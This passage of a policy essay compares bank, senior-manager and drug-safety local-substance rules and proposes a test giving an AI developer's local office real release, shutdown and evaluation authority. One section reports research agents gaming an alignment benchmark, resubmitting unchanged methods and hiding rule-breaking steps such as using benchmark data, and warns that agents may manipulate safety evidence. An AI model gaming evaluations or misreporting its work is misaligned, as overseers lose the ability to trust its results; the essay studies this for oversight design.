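National regulators applied the principles unevenly. ESMA's *Peer review into the NCAs’ handling of relocation to the EU* (2022) examined licences granted between June 2017 and December 2020 in selected countries. Cyprus and Germany let some small investment firms operate with the equivalent of fewer than two full-time managers. France, Ireland and the Netherlands each licensed trading venues with fewer staff working inside the EU than outside it. The Dutch regulator considered full autonomy impossible for a subsidiary that depended on its group's headquarters. Of the four countries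 reviewed for fund managers, only France fully met expectations on staff and technical resources, and none fully met those on delegation.

Regulators often relied on proportionality, the principle that small firms should face lighter requirements. But they disagreed about what counted as small, and some thresholds for fund managers were up to twenty times higher in one country than in another.

Ireland's central bank rejected the findings on its fund managers. According to The Irish Times' *Central Bank rejects negative European watchdog findings on Brexit-related approvals* (2022), the bank called its approval process rigorous and "substance-focused", and the criticism rested on a small sample of firms. ESMA itself had said that its sample of files could not support general conclusions. Even so, the trading venue finding is hard to dismiss, because it applied to all three countries and concerned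 where people worked, which is easy to check.

The same review praised Ireland for some of the most practical safeguards. Ireland's central bank required relocated trading venues to have an independent chair, and barred people in certain roles from holding a second post. It also required a local disaster recovery site and a kill switch that the venue could use without going through an intermediary, so that local managers could stop trading without relying on headquarters.

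### Why an empty bank is dangerous

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, worried that banks leaving London would set up subsidiaries that signed contracts with EU clients while people elsewhere managed the risk. In February 2018 it described an "empty shell" bank as one without enough local staff, risk management or independence to keep operating safely or close its positions smoothly in a crisis.

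Suppose a German manufacturer wants protection against rising interest rates on a €100 million loan. It buys a contract from an American bank's Frankfurt subsidiary, which simultaneously makes a mirror-image contract with its London affiliate, an arrangement called a back-to-back trade. If rates rise, the London affiliate pays the Frankfurt subsidiary, which pays the manufacturer. On paper the subsidiary has no exposure to interest rates, and it needs hardly any traders. But if the London affiliate collapses, the subsidiary still owes the manufacturer, has lost its own protection, and employs nobody who can arrange a replacement.

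Andrea Enria, then chair of the ECB's supervisory board, gave two further reasons in a 2022 blog post, *The desks mapping review*. He wrote that a bank that manages its risks offshore is harder to understand even in normal times, because decisions become less transparent. Sending risk and revenue abroad can also weaken local managers' incentives.

The ECB's *Supervisory expectations on booking models* (2018) covers more than staff numbers. Executives based in the EU should have full control of the subsidiary's balance sheet, and the subsidiary should be able to produce complete risk reports every day. When judging whether directors have enough time, supervisors consider their other posts and their travel. The subsidiary should share managers and key staff with another part of the group, or borrow them from it, only in exceptional cases.

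The most demanding expectation is that the subsidiary can keep operating if it loses access to its parent. It has to show that it employs enough people with the knowledge and authority to cope, and that it can trade with outside firms in its own name. This is a better test of independence than board minutes because it shows what the local staff could do without the parent's help.

### The trading-desk review

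Most banks fell well short. In May 2020 the ECB began its desk-mapping review, which examined their trading desks one by one. A desk is a team that trades one kind of product, such as government bonds. The eight banks under scrutiny were JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, HSBC, Barclays and UBS, according to Global Trading's *ECB orders banks to bolster empty shell trading desks*. The review covered seven of them because the ECB had already dealt with the other one.

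It found 264 desks, which together earned €4 billion in net trading income. About 70 percent used back-to-back trades. About 20 percent were split desks, in which a smaller copy of the main offshore desk manages the risk that arises in the EU. About one desk in ten worked in some other way.

The ECB ranked banks' trading desks by risk, income, trading volume and number of trades, and chose 56 for action. These were about a fifth of the desks but held around 40 percent of the risk-weighted assets. The ECB wanted banks to run 14 of the 56 entirely from within the EU and give the other 42 much stronger local teams (*Post-Brexit stocktake and the way forward*, 2023). It expected the number of traders to rise by 132, to 306.

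The ECB planned binding decisions for the 56 desks, addressed to each bank. Enria wrote that a decision could require a head of desk inside the EU subsidiary, with clear reporting lines and pay linked to that subsidiary's performance. It could also require enough senior traders, controls on trades that staff elsewhere book to the subsidiary, and less reliance on hedging within the group. The pay rule is clever because a desk head whose bonus depends on the London office will probably defer to it. The rule would need rethinking for safety staff, because pay tied to the subsidiary's profit could give them a reason to ignore a danger.

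The process was slow. The ECB had planned to issue its decisions by the end of 2022, according to Oman Observer's *ECB gives banks final post-Brexit orders*, but it was still considering the banks' comments in November 2023. Banks would have up to 18 months to comply after the decisions, so a bank that used all of that time would have finished in mid-2025 at the earliest, five years after the review began.

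The demands do not seem to have kept banks away. By the end of 2022, the largest international banks had moved about €1.6 trillion of assets to the EU, more than the €1.2 trillion they had agreed with the ECB in 2018. The ECB also reported in 2023 that some had begun hiring locally for business reasons and were no longer arguing about whom to move from London. But assets can move without people, and the figure of 306 traders is how many the ECB expected, not how many the banks hired.

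A supervisor can publish detailed expectations about local managers, but it needs a legal basis to act when a bank refuses to meet them. In June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it had reviewed about 130 guidance documents, and stressed that its expectations create no new legal obligations. *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (Elderson, 2026) adds that departing from a guide should not by itself cause supervisors to act. They should identify a risk at the particular bank and connect it to the law. *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) lists 39 documents due to be dropped or replaced. The list includes a benchmark for how much time outside directors should devote to a bank, but not the 2018 expectations for relocated banks.

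### Britain's named executives

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, because so many committees had shared each decision that no individual seemed responsible. Parliament responded by creating the Senior Managers Regime, which applied to banks from March 2016 and later to insurers and most other financial firms.

The firm must first divide responsibility among its senior managers. Each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and a bank must also keep a map showing how these fit together and who reports to whom. Regulators require the firm to assign some responsibilities to somebody, such as its defences against financial crime. If no statement covers an important activity, the gap is visible before anything goes wrong.

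The regulator then has to approve the person before they start. The regulator is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or, for banks and insurers, often the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. It can interview candidates, attach conditions or refuse, so a bank cannot simply give the title of chief risk officer to a lawyer who will do as they are told.

Once in the job, a senior manager must take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the firm from breaking the rules. The regulator can fine or ban a manager who did not take those steps if the firm broke a rule in an activity the manager was responsible for. A manager who asked the right questions, followed up on the answers and reported problems to the board may have a good defence even if the bank failed.

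Parliament's 2013 legislation would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, much as a high-risk intellectual property company in Cayman has to prove its substance. The government dropped this requirement before it took effect, after objections that it was unfair to individuals, so the regulator now has to prove that a manager did not take reasonable steps.

Under the regime, an executive at a foreign parent who has significant influence over how a British bank runs its regulated business may also need approval as a "group entity senior manager", wherever they live. If the real decision-maker is in New York, the regulator can insist on approving that person, whereas local staffing rules would cover only the staff in London.

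By the end of 2024 the regulators had published only a handful of fines against senior managers under the regime. The first was a £642,430 fine in 2018 against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2024 the FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 for not telling it about a tax penalty. Both cases concerned the person's own conduct more than their supervision of a business.

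TSB is a more useful example. In 2018 the British bank, which was owned by the Spanish bank Sabadell, moved its customers to a new computer platform that another Sabadell company had built and would operate. The platform failed, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the Sabadell company properly. He had not obtained enough assurance that the company was ready.

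Abarca was therefore personally responsible for challenging a company in his own group, which a local manager in a nominal entity would not do. His fine was small and came five years after the failure. But regulators can also impose a ban, which can end a career, and that gives managers a reason to refuse when headquarters wants to hurry. It is hard to know how often managers have refused, because decisions to delay seldom become public. The small number of penalties could mean that managers are more careful, or that regulators find the cases too hard to prove.

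### The person responsible for drug safety

A company that sells a medicine in the EU must keep monitoring it for side effects, a task known as pharmacovigilance. The EU's medicines directive requires the company to have a qualified person for this task "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. That person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's whole safety monitoring system. After Brexit, companies whose qualified person lived in Britain had to appoint someone in the EU.

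The European Medicines Agency's guidance makes the qualified person the regulators' single contact for drug safety, available 24 hours a day. The company needs a back-up for holidays and illness. The qualified person must have practical and theoretical knowledge of the work and, if not medically trained, must have help from someone who is.

EU law also requires a medicines company to give its qualified person enough authority to influence how its safety system performs. The company must keep a master file describing that system, including where it collects reports of side effects and which tasks it has outsourced. The qualified person has authority over this file and must be aware of emerging safety concerns with any of the company's medicines. By comparison, the representative that a foreign AI developer appoints under the EU AI Act checks documents and answers questions, but isn't responsible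 for the system the documents describe.

One person can do this job for several companies if they can meet all their duties to each. There is a market for such services, as there is in Madeira and in Cayman's outsourcing industry. As a safeguard, regulators inspect companies on site, compare the master file with what staff really do, and trace individual reports through the system.

An inspection of Roche in 2012 shows why the local person's access to foreign data matters. British inspectors learned that a programme for patients in the United States had collected about 80,000 reports that Roche had not assessed for possible side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths, which the medicines may not have caused. A later EU review found that the failure had not changed the balance of benefits and risks of the drugs concerned. Roche had a qualified person in Europe, but the reports had not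 entered the system that person was supposed to oversee.

The qualified person also cannot take a medicine off the market alone. They can advise the company to do so and answer a regulator's questions honestly, but the company or the authorities decide. EU law gives a stronger power to a manufacturing specialist, also called a qualified person, who must certify each batch before the company may sell it. This power suits manufacturing because a factory can hold back one batch at little cost, while withdrawing a whole medicine may harm patients who need it.

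| What regulators check | Relocated banks in the EU | Senior managers in Britain | Drug-safety person in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | Desk heads report into the EU subsidiary | A map shows who answers to whom | National safety contacts report to the qualified person |
| Time | Other posts and travel count against directors | Regulators can consider other commitments before approval | Continuous availability, with a back-up |
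| Information | Local staff produce daily risk reports | Managers must seek the facts they need | Control of the master file, and knowledge of new safety concerns |
| Power to refuse | Local executives control what the subsidiary takes on | No special veto, but a personal reason to object | Influence over the safety system, but no veto over sales |
| Personal consequences | Supervisors can remove unsuitable directors | Fines and bans | Depend mainly on national law; EU fines target the company |

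### What the firms object to

Banks complain most about duplication. A group that already has an expert team in London has to build a second one in Paris or Frankfurt. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents more than 150 banks and other firms, makes a similar argument in its lobbying, though mostly about barriers between EU countries, not the move from London. AFME's *Targeted Consultation on the Competitiveness of the EU Banking Sector* (2026) criticises authorities that keep overlapping mandates instead of deferring to each other, and says the duplicated requirements hurt most in capital markets, where scale matters. AFME also complains that the ECB sometimes acts as a "quasi-regulator".

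Local requirements can also trap money. AFME estimates that more than €225 billion of capital and €250 billion of liquidity sit in subsidiaries of EU banking groups because authorities will not let the groups move them freely across borders, according to Finadium's *AFME says €475bn in capital and liquidity trapped at EU banks*. AFME argues that in a crisis a parent may then be unable to help a struggling subsidiary, or a subsidiary to help a struggling parent.

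There is also a serious argument that splitting a team makes risk harder to control. If Frankfurt would lose €10 million when the dollar falls and London would gain €10 million, a single team can see that the group has no overall exposure. Two separate teams might each pay for protection that the group doesn't need, or miss a danger that appears only when someone adds up all the positions. Britain's FCA gave this argument more weight. In 2018 it said it was open to back-to-back trades and remote booking if firms controlled the risks to clients and markets, according to JD Supra's *Key Regulatory Topics* (2018). But the risk would stay in London, so the FCA had less reason to object to these arrangements.

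The ECB accepted part of this. Enria agreed that a central team may manage some foreign exchange risk more efficiently, and said the ECB would also take account of complex products. The ECB set no target for how much business had to move, and left nearly four-fifths of the desks out of its binding decisions. Its 2018 expectations also let a bank use the same risk methods worldwide as long as people in the EU apply them there.

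Both sides fear that resources will be trapped in a crisis. AFME wants authorities to let money flow within a group when one happens. Enria expected foreign authorities and parent companies to protect themselves first, leaving the EU subsidiary with contracts it could not manage. The ECB's position seems stronger for groups based outside the EU, because the ECB has no power over what their home governments would do. AFME's is stronger for groups operating across countries that share a supervisor.

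Firms complain that approvals under the British regime delay hiring and that the paperwork is excessive. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to halve the regime's burden, partly by requiring approval for fewer roles, while keeping individual accountability.

### What depends on a licence

These regulators can insist on real local managers because a company needs the regulator's permission to operate. ESMA could tell national authorities to reject letter-box firms because each firm had to apply for authorisation. The British regulators can refuse a candidate because the firm may not fill the post without their approval. A drug company must prove that it has a qualified person when it applies to sell a medicine, and an authority that finds serious failures can suspend the medicine's authorisation.

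A licence also gives the supervisor a continuing relationship with the local company. In July 2026 the ECB told banks to fix weaknesses in their defences against AI-related cyber threats by 31 October. The order covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley (Pape 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The ECB already knew which companies to address and what it could do if they ignored the deadline.

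AI developers do not need a comparable licence in the EU, California or New York. They have duties before and after releasing a model, but nobody has to approve the company or its managers first. The European Commission can demand that a model be changed or withdrawn, but by then a nominal entity would already have allowed the developer to release it.

Several of these features would work without a licence. A legislature could require a developer to name a responsible person, keep that person available at all hours, give them access to safety data, and record who is responsible for each decision. It could also make the responsible person personally liable for failing to take reasonable steps. A regulator could enforce these ordinary legal duties with fines. Approval before appointment, however, needs a rule that the person may not start, or the company may not operate, until the regulator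 agrees.

The power to refuse a licence helps only if regulators are willing to use it. The authorities in ESMA's review still approved firms whose managers were part-time, and venues that did most of their work abroad, often on the understanding that they would add people later. Germany had set no deadline for some of these promises and had no formal record covering all of them.

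## What would count as substance for an AI developer?

An AI developer would have substance in a country if people working there did real safety work, saw test results before a release, and could stop that release in their own market without the parent company's consent. This test would adapt the three parts of the Cayman law. It would replace core income-generating activities with core safety activities, and the rules about board meetings with a requirement for decision authority. "Adequate" staff would mean enough people to do certain jobs, whatever the company earns. The details have to come from developers' own safety policies, EU guidance, and the tax and banking rules the test would be based on.

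### Which safety work can a local office do?

Developers already describe much of this work in public. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The EU's version is set out in most detail in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They can do this work, and the work the Act itself requires, outside Europe.

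The five core safety activities differ in how easily they can move.

| Core safety activity | What a local office could do | What usually stays at the main laboratory | What an outside firm could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation | Run tests over a secure connection, especially in local languages | Test unfinished versions and fix what the tests find | Run specialist tests and give an independent opinion |
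| Release decisions | Approve, delay or refuse a release in its own market | Decide whether to release the model at all | Advise |
| Monitoring | Review suspicious local use | Run the automated systems that watch all traffic | Look for signs of misuse in public sources |
| Incident response | Cut off local access and deal with local authorities | Find the technical cause and repair the model | Help investigate |
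| Protection of model weights | Guard any copy stored in the country | Guard the original | Test the defences |

Evaluation is the easiest activity to outsource. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model policy based on the EU code, covers independent external assessors as well as the developer's own evaluation teams. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), outside reviewers of the company's risk reports see almost everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their comments. A local office could rely on reviewers like these and still have substance, as long as someone there understood the findings and could act on them. It could not do the same with the release decision, because an outside firm would not bear the consequences of approving a release.

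A country should be more reluctant to require local protection of weights than any other local activity. Giving developers credit for storing a copy locally would create another target for thieves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encryption, continuous monitoring, physical security and a requirement that several people approve access to unreleased weights. A developer would have to repeat these protections at every new site. The test should therefore require local protection only where the developer already keeps weights in the country.

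Cayman's tax law requires a company to carry out locally the core activities that produce its income. An equivalent safety rule would require a developer to make release decisions and respond to incidents locally, because a regulator may need these done quickly. Local staff should also take part in evaluation, or they will not understand what they are deciding. The developer can do its other safety work wherever it does it best.

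### Who approves a release today?

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or somebody the chief executive chooses, decides whether to release a new model. A Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence about the model and recommends what to do. The decision-maker appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

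OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and EU rules. The framework names another company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the EU provider of OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI writes that the Irish company's directors "exercise systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes". For more detail on how OpenAI decides on releases, the framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, whose rules on decisions do not mention the Irish board.

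The Irish directors may have more power in practice, since directors are normally responsible for what their company does. But a regulator reading the two documents could not tell whether the directors can delay a European launch. The answer may also change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

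Anthropic gives the decision to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of the safety policy. After approving a risk report, they normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its mission. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

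Google DeepMind is less specific. A summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* says an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case for a model with critical capabilities before general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind added a governance section in April 2026, but a review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it thin. The laboratory is based in London and its parent company in California, so a British regulator would want to know where that body meets, because even a large, excellent safety staff in Britain might not include anyone who can stop a release.

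A developer controlled from its headquarters can still act cautiously. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. But under OpenAI's published rules, nobody in an overseas office could have forced the delay if the chief executive had disagreed.

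The EU code requires companies to describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing the most serious risks. A substance test could also require them to state where each of those people works and what they can decide alone.

### Four signs of decision authority

Titles and organisation charts are easy to change, so a regulator should define decision authority by facts it can check.

**Access.** Local safety staff need to see full test results early enough to act on them. This is a modest demand, since Anthropic already promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of test results, but a summary might leave out a worrying result. A regulator could check the access logs. If a model launched on 20 May and the local safety lead first opened the results on 19 May, the local approval was probably a formality.

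**Power.** Someone local must be able to delay or withdraw the model in that country even if the chief executive objects. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fail this part of the test because it can only make recommendations. The power could be limited to a fixed period, such as 30 days, after which the regulator would decide. A contract between parent and subsidiary would not be enough, because the parent can replace the subsidiary's directors and change the contract. The law would have to forbid releasing a model without the local person's signature, as EU medicines law does for each batch of a drug.

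**Technical means.** The model will often run in a data centre abroad, so a local office's refusal has no effect unless somebody can cut off access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which suggests that a developer could cut off access quickly. It could give its local office a control that blocks access for customers in that country. Some individuals would get around the block, but most businesses would not try.

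A regulator could test whether the local office can act on its own with an unannounced drill. It would ask the person on duty to cut off a test account without calling headquarters, and time how long it took. If the developer plans to publish a model's weights, the local office has to act before publication.

**Protection from dismissal.** A safety officer who can be fired for refusing a launch has little authority. The officer could have a fixed term of several years, pay that doesn't depend on launch dates, and a right to have the regulator hear the reasons before any dismissal. EU data protection law already forbids companies from dismissing their data protection officers for doing their job. Anthropic's promise to protect employees who report violations of its safety policy is narrower, because an officer who refuses a release that the policy allows has not reported a violation.

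An office needs all four. Its staff need to see the results to judge whether to refuse a release, and without the power to act on those results they would only be auditors.

A past refusal by the office would also reassure a regulator. But the regulator should not fail an office just because it has never refused, since it may only have seen safe models. The regulator also cannot rule out that an officer with every formal power will defer to headquarters out of loyalty or ambition. Personal liability, like that of senior bank managers in Britain, would at least give the officer a reason not to defer.

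### How many people are enough?

The tax tests measure adequate staffing against income. A safety test needs another yardstick, and all the obvious ones have flaws.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model, is hard to move between affiliates, and the AI Act already uses it. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they warned that the current threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Training compute is also a poor measure of the work needed in a particular country. The developer of a very large model with 10,000 users in Portugal doesn't need a large team in Lisbon to monitor how people use it.

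The number of local users is a better guide to how much monitoring and incident response is needed, since 20 million people will generate more alarms than 200,000. But it doesn't measure danger well, because a model with 50 users in biology laboratories might need more attention than a popular homework helper. Users can also be hard to count. Nobody can count the users of a downloaded model, and a developer may not know how many people reach its model through another company's app.

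Auditors can check revenue, but a group can book its sales elsewhere, and a free model has none.

Risk level is the measure closest to the law's purpose. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyber attacks. A model in the lowest tier offers help comparable to what is publicly available, while one in the highest might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The higher-tier model should need a stronger local team even if both have the same number of users. But the developer grades its own model, and would have a new reason to choose a lower tier when the grade determines its staffing requirement, so an outside evaluator would have to confirm the grade. The regulator would also need one scale for all developers. OpenAI's tiers for manipulation, and most of those for loss of control, are still exploratory.

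A regulator could also measure how much computing power goes into safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute costs. That figure gives some indication of the whole group's effort, which a staff list would not show. But it isn't specific to any one country, and a developer with inefficient monitoring would look more careful than one that did the same monitoring with less computing power.

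It is probably best to base the jobs that must exist locally on the risk level, and the number of monitoring staff on the number of users. Some staffing numbers can then be calculated from the work required. For example, if a dangerous model needs a safety officer on duty at all times, there are 168 hours to cover each week. At 35 hours per officer, that takes 4.8 people, or about six after allowing for holidays and illness. A regulator can defend that number more easily than a ratio of staff to revenue.

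### When AI agents do the work

AI agents can already do some safety research, so headcount is a weak measure of how much a developer does. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again.

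For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to suggest a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents cost $128 for 6.4 hours, not including chips, and one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

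The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods. All ten problems also came with ready-made tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe has no such test, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving the developer confident in an unsafe model.

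Agents also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules, such as using data from the benchmark. Another AI system checked the runs, so the true number may be higher.

If a law counted AI agents as staff, a developer could pay $140,000 in model fees to run 1,000 of them for a 35-hour week. The agents would run in whichever data centre had room, so calling them local would mean little. If the law ignored agents but kept a high staffing minimum, the developer might employ 40 people just to watch agents do the work.

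A better test would treat AI agents as equipment and require people only for work that needs a person. Somebody has to choose what to test, judge whether the evidence is good enough, refuse a release and answer the regulator's questions. Those people also need a way to repeat important tests without using the developer's own agents, which may have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's policy says developers should consider this possibility when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

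### Models that never go on sale

Local power over releases doesn't cover models that the developer uses only internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training them. Internal models can still harm outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

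Company policies cover some of these models. OpenAI's framework applies to AI agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. Anthropic says it will publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

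The important decisions about an internal model are therefore whether to keep training it, whether to let employees use it, and how much it may do unsupervised. Developers make these decisions at the main laboratory. The laboratory's host country could apply a substance test to those decisions, but hardly needs to, because the staff, computers and managers are already there.

A country that is only a customer has much less influence, so a substance test is a weak tool for this problem. The country could require the developer to tell its local office when it starts using a model more powerful than anything on sale, and to share the test results, but it could not stop the training. Existing products would also be hard to use as leverage, because cutting off a safe chatbot would punish its users for something that happened in a laboratory abroad.

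The law could at least define "release" broadly. Mills describes a proposal for a company to keep its most capable models internal but give outsiders some access to them through products in fields such as science and mathematics. If a drug company in Belgium pays for answers from such a model, the model is on the Belgian market, even if customers never learn its name. The local office should be able to suspend that service too.

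### A company that only holds the weights

Cayman law would probably treat a company that earns money from model weights as an intellectual property business, though weights alone might not meet the legal definition. Ogier's *Economic Substance Considerations For Tech Businesses In The Cayman Islands* (2022) counts software as an intellectual property asset, including software that customers use online. But the legal definition, reproduced in Maples' *Cayman Islands Economic Substance Requirements*, refers to rights such as copyrights and patents. Weights are numbers that an automated process produces, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects them. A group would usually transfer code, patents and a brand name along with the weights, and those would make the company an intellectual property business.

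Suppose a developer trains a model in California, sells it to its Cayman subsidiary for $500 million and then pays the subsidiary to use it. As with the software group's patents, the law would presume that the subsidiary fails the test, because it bought the model from its own group and earns income from the group's use of it. The presumption would also apply if the subsidiary sold access to outside customers but relied on the group's salespeople to arrange the contracts.

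If the subsidiary gave the weights away instead, it would have no income from them and would not have to pass the test. That exemption makes sense for a tax on profits, but it is backwards for safety, because published weights are the hardest to control.

If an AI company holds weights it did not develop, a presumption that it fails the substance test would be suitable. It cannot repair the model, and it knows only what others have told it about the model's behavior. The tax presumption depends on who has controlled the asset, now and in the past, and the safety version would depend on who has controlled the model's evaluation, access, release and withdrawal. A company that received the weights last month has no history of such control, so it would have to show that the people who evaluated the model now work for it.

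The presumption should not apply to everyone who has a copy of a model. A cloud company may store a customer's encrypted weights, and a university may run a model it downloaded. Neither helps a developer avoid its regulator. The rule could apply only to companies in the developer's own group that own a frontier model or offer it to others.

### An office that fails, and how it could pass

Suppose a developer called ModelCo has 120 safety staff at its headquarters and sells a high-risk model in another country. Its office there employs 40 salespeople and two compliance officers. The compliance officers file documents and forward the regulator's questions. They first see a model's test results on launch day, at the same time as the public.

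This office might pass a test based on staff, premises and spending, because it has 42 employees and a lease. It should fail a safety test, because nobody there evaluates models, responds to incidents or has the power to delay a launch.

ModelCo then joins four other developers in hiring six safety specialists from a service firm. The specialists divide their time equally among the five, so each developer gets 1.2 full-time posts. This count is accurate and would satisfy a ban on double counting. But at 35 hours per post, ModelCo gets 42 hours of cover a week and has nobody on duty for the other 126.

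Confidentiality is a bigger problem. The specialists spend 80 percent of their time working for ModelCo's competitors, so ModelCo will not want to show them the results for an unreleased model. Without those results, they cannot judge whether the model is ready.

To pass, ModelCo hires 11 people of its own. Six take turns as duty officer, and four are evaluators who run some tests themselves and check the rest. The eleventh is the head of local safety, who must sign off before any release in that country. ModelCo then gives them the powers listed in the last column.

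| | Original office | With shared specialists | Office that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and compliance staff | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Full-time safety posts | 0 | 1.2 | 11 |
| Hours a week with a safety officer on duty | 0 | 42 at most | 168 |
| Sees full test results | On launch day | On launch day | 14 days before launch |
| Can delay a local release | No | No | Yes, for 30 days |
| Can cut off local access | No | No | Yes, within 15 minutes in a drill |
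| Protection from dismissal | None | None | Three-year term, and the regulator hears the reasons first |

A regulator should give more weight to the powers in the last four rows than to the number of posts. If ModelCo hired the same 11 people without giving them those powers, its office should still fail the test. A developer with a less dangerous model might need only a head of safety, one evaluator and cover during office hours.

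### Would local teams weaken the main one?

The best reason to oppose such a test is that it could separate people who work better together. The researchers whose concerns led OpenAI to delay GPT-6.1 Astra probably understood the model because they worked close to the people who built it. If ModelCo filled its new office with people from headquarters, the main team would shrink from 120 to 109, or by 9 percent. If five countries imposed the same requirement, the team would lose 55 people, or 46 percent.

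Hiring new people would not fully solve this, because there are too few qualified candidates. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code say the market for top AI talent willing to work in government is extremely tight, and they want the European Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A local office would compete with its own regulator for candidates. More people would also know about unreleased models, which would make leaks more likely.

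Most of the local jobs do not require a leading AI researcher. A duty officer needs training, good judgement and the nerve to cut off a service at three in the morning, and power grids and hospitals already employ people like that. Only ModelCo's four evaluators in each country would come from the scarcest group, for a total of 20 across five countries. The law could also exclude from the local staff count anyone whose transfer left the main team smaller.

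Distance from the laboratory may even help. Mills reports that employees who know what releasing the strongest models could mean fear that executives will put profit before safety. A local officer with a protected job and no stake in the launch date may find it easier to refuse a release. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, and a local officer will not hear about strange results from engineers in casual conversation. Regular visits to the laboratory and a right to question the people who trained the model would reduce this problem.

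The objection is strongest if many countries each demand their own team. Neighbouring countries could avoid this by accepting one regional office, provided each kept the right to call the office's duty officer and ask for a pause in its own market. Five countries might then share 15 people instead of requiring 55. One regional office could serve all 27 EU member states, because the EU's AI Office supervises these models for the whole bloc.

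## Would such a requirement be lawful, and could governments abuse it?

A country can usually set conditions for companies that join its register or ask it for a legal advantage. Its legal position is weaker if it requires foreign AI developers to open an office before serving its customers, because several trade agreements forbid such rules unless an exception applies. Any version of the test that places people with real decision-making power in a country also means that its police could detain them. Governments have already pressured internet platforms through the platforms' local staff, and in Russia this led Apple and Google to remove an opposition app during an election.

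### Trade agreements that ban local-office rules

Article 15.6 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars a member government from requiring a supplier from another member to open a local office or company, or to be resident, "as a condition for the cross-border supply of a service". Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* reproduces the text. Article 10.6 of the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, is almost identical, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*. The CPTPP's members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

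If Canada required an American developer to employ a safety team in Toronto before selling chatbot subscriptions to Canadians, the requirement would conflict with Article 15.6, which bans local presence requirements even when Canadian developers face the same rule. Requiring an authorised representative is probably safer, since the developer can appoint a local law firm without opening its own office or subsidiary.

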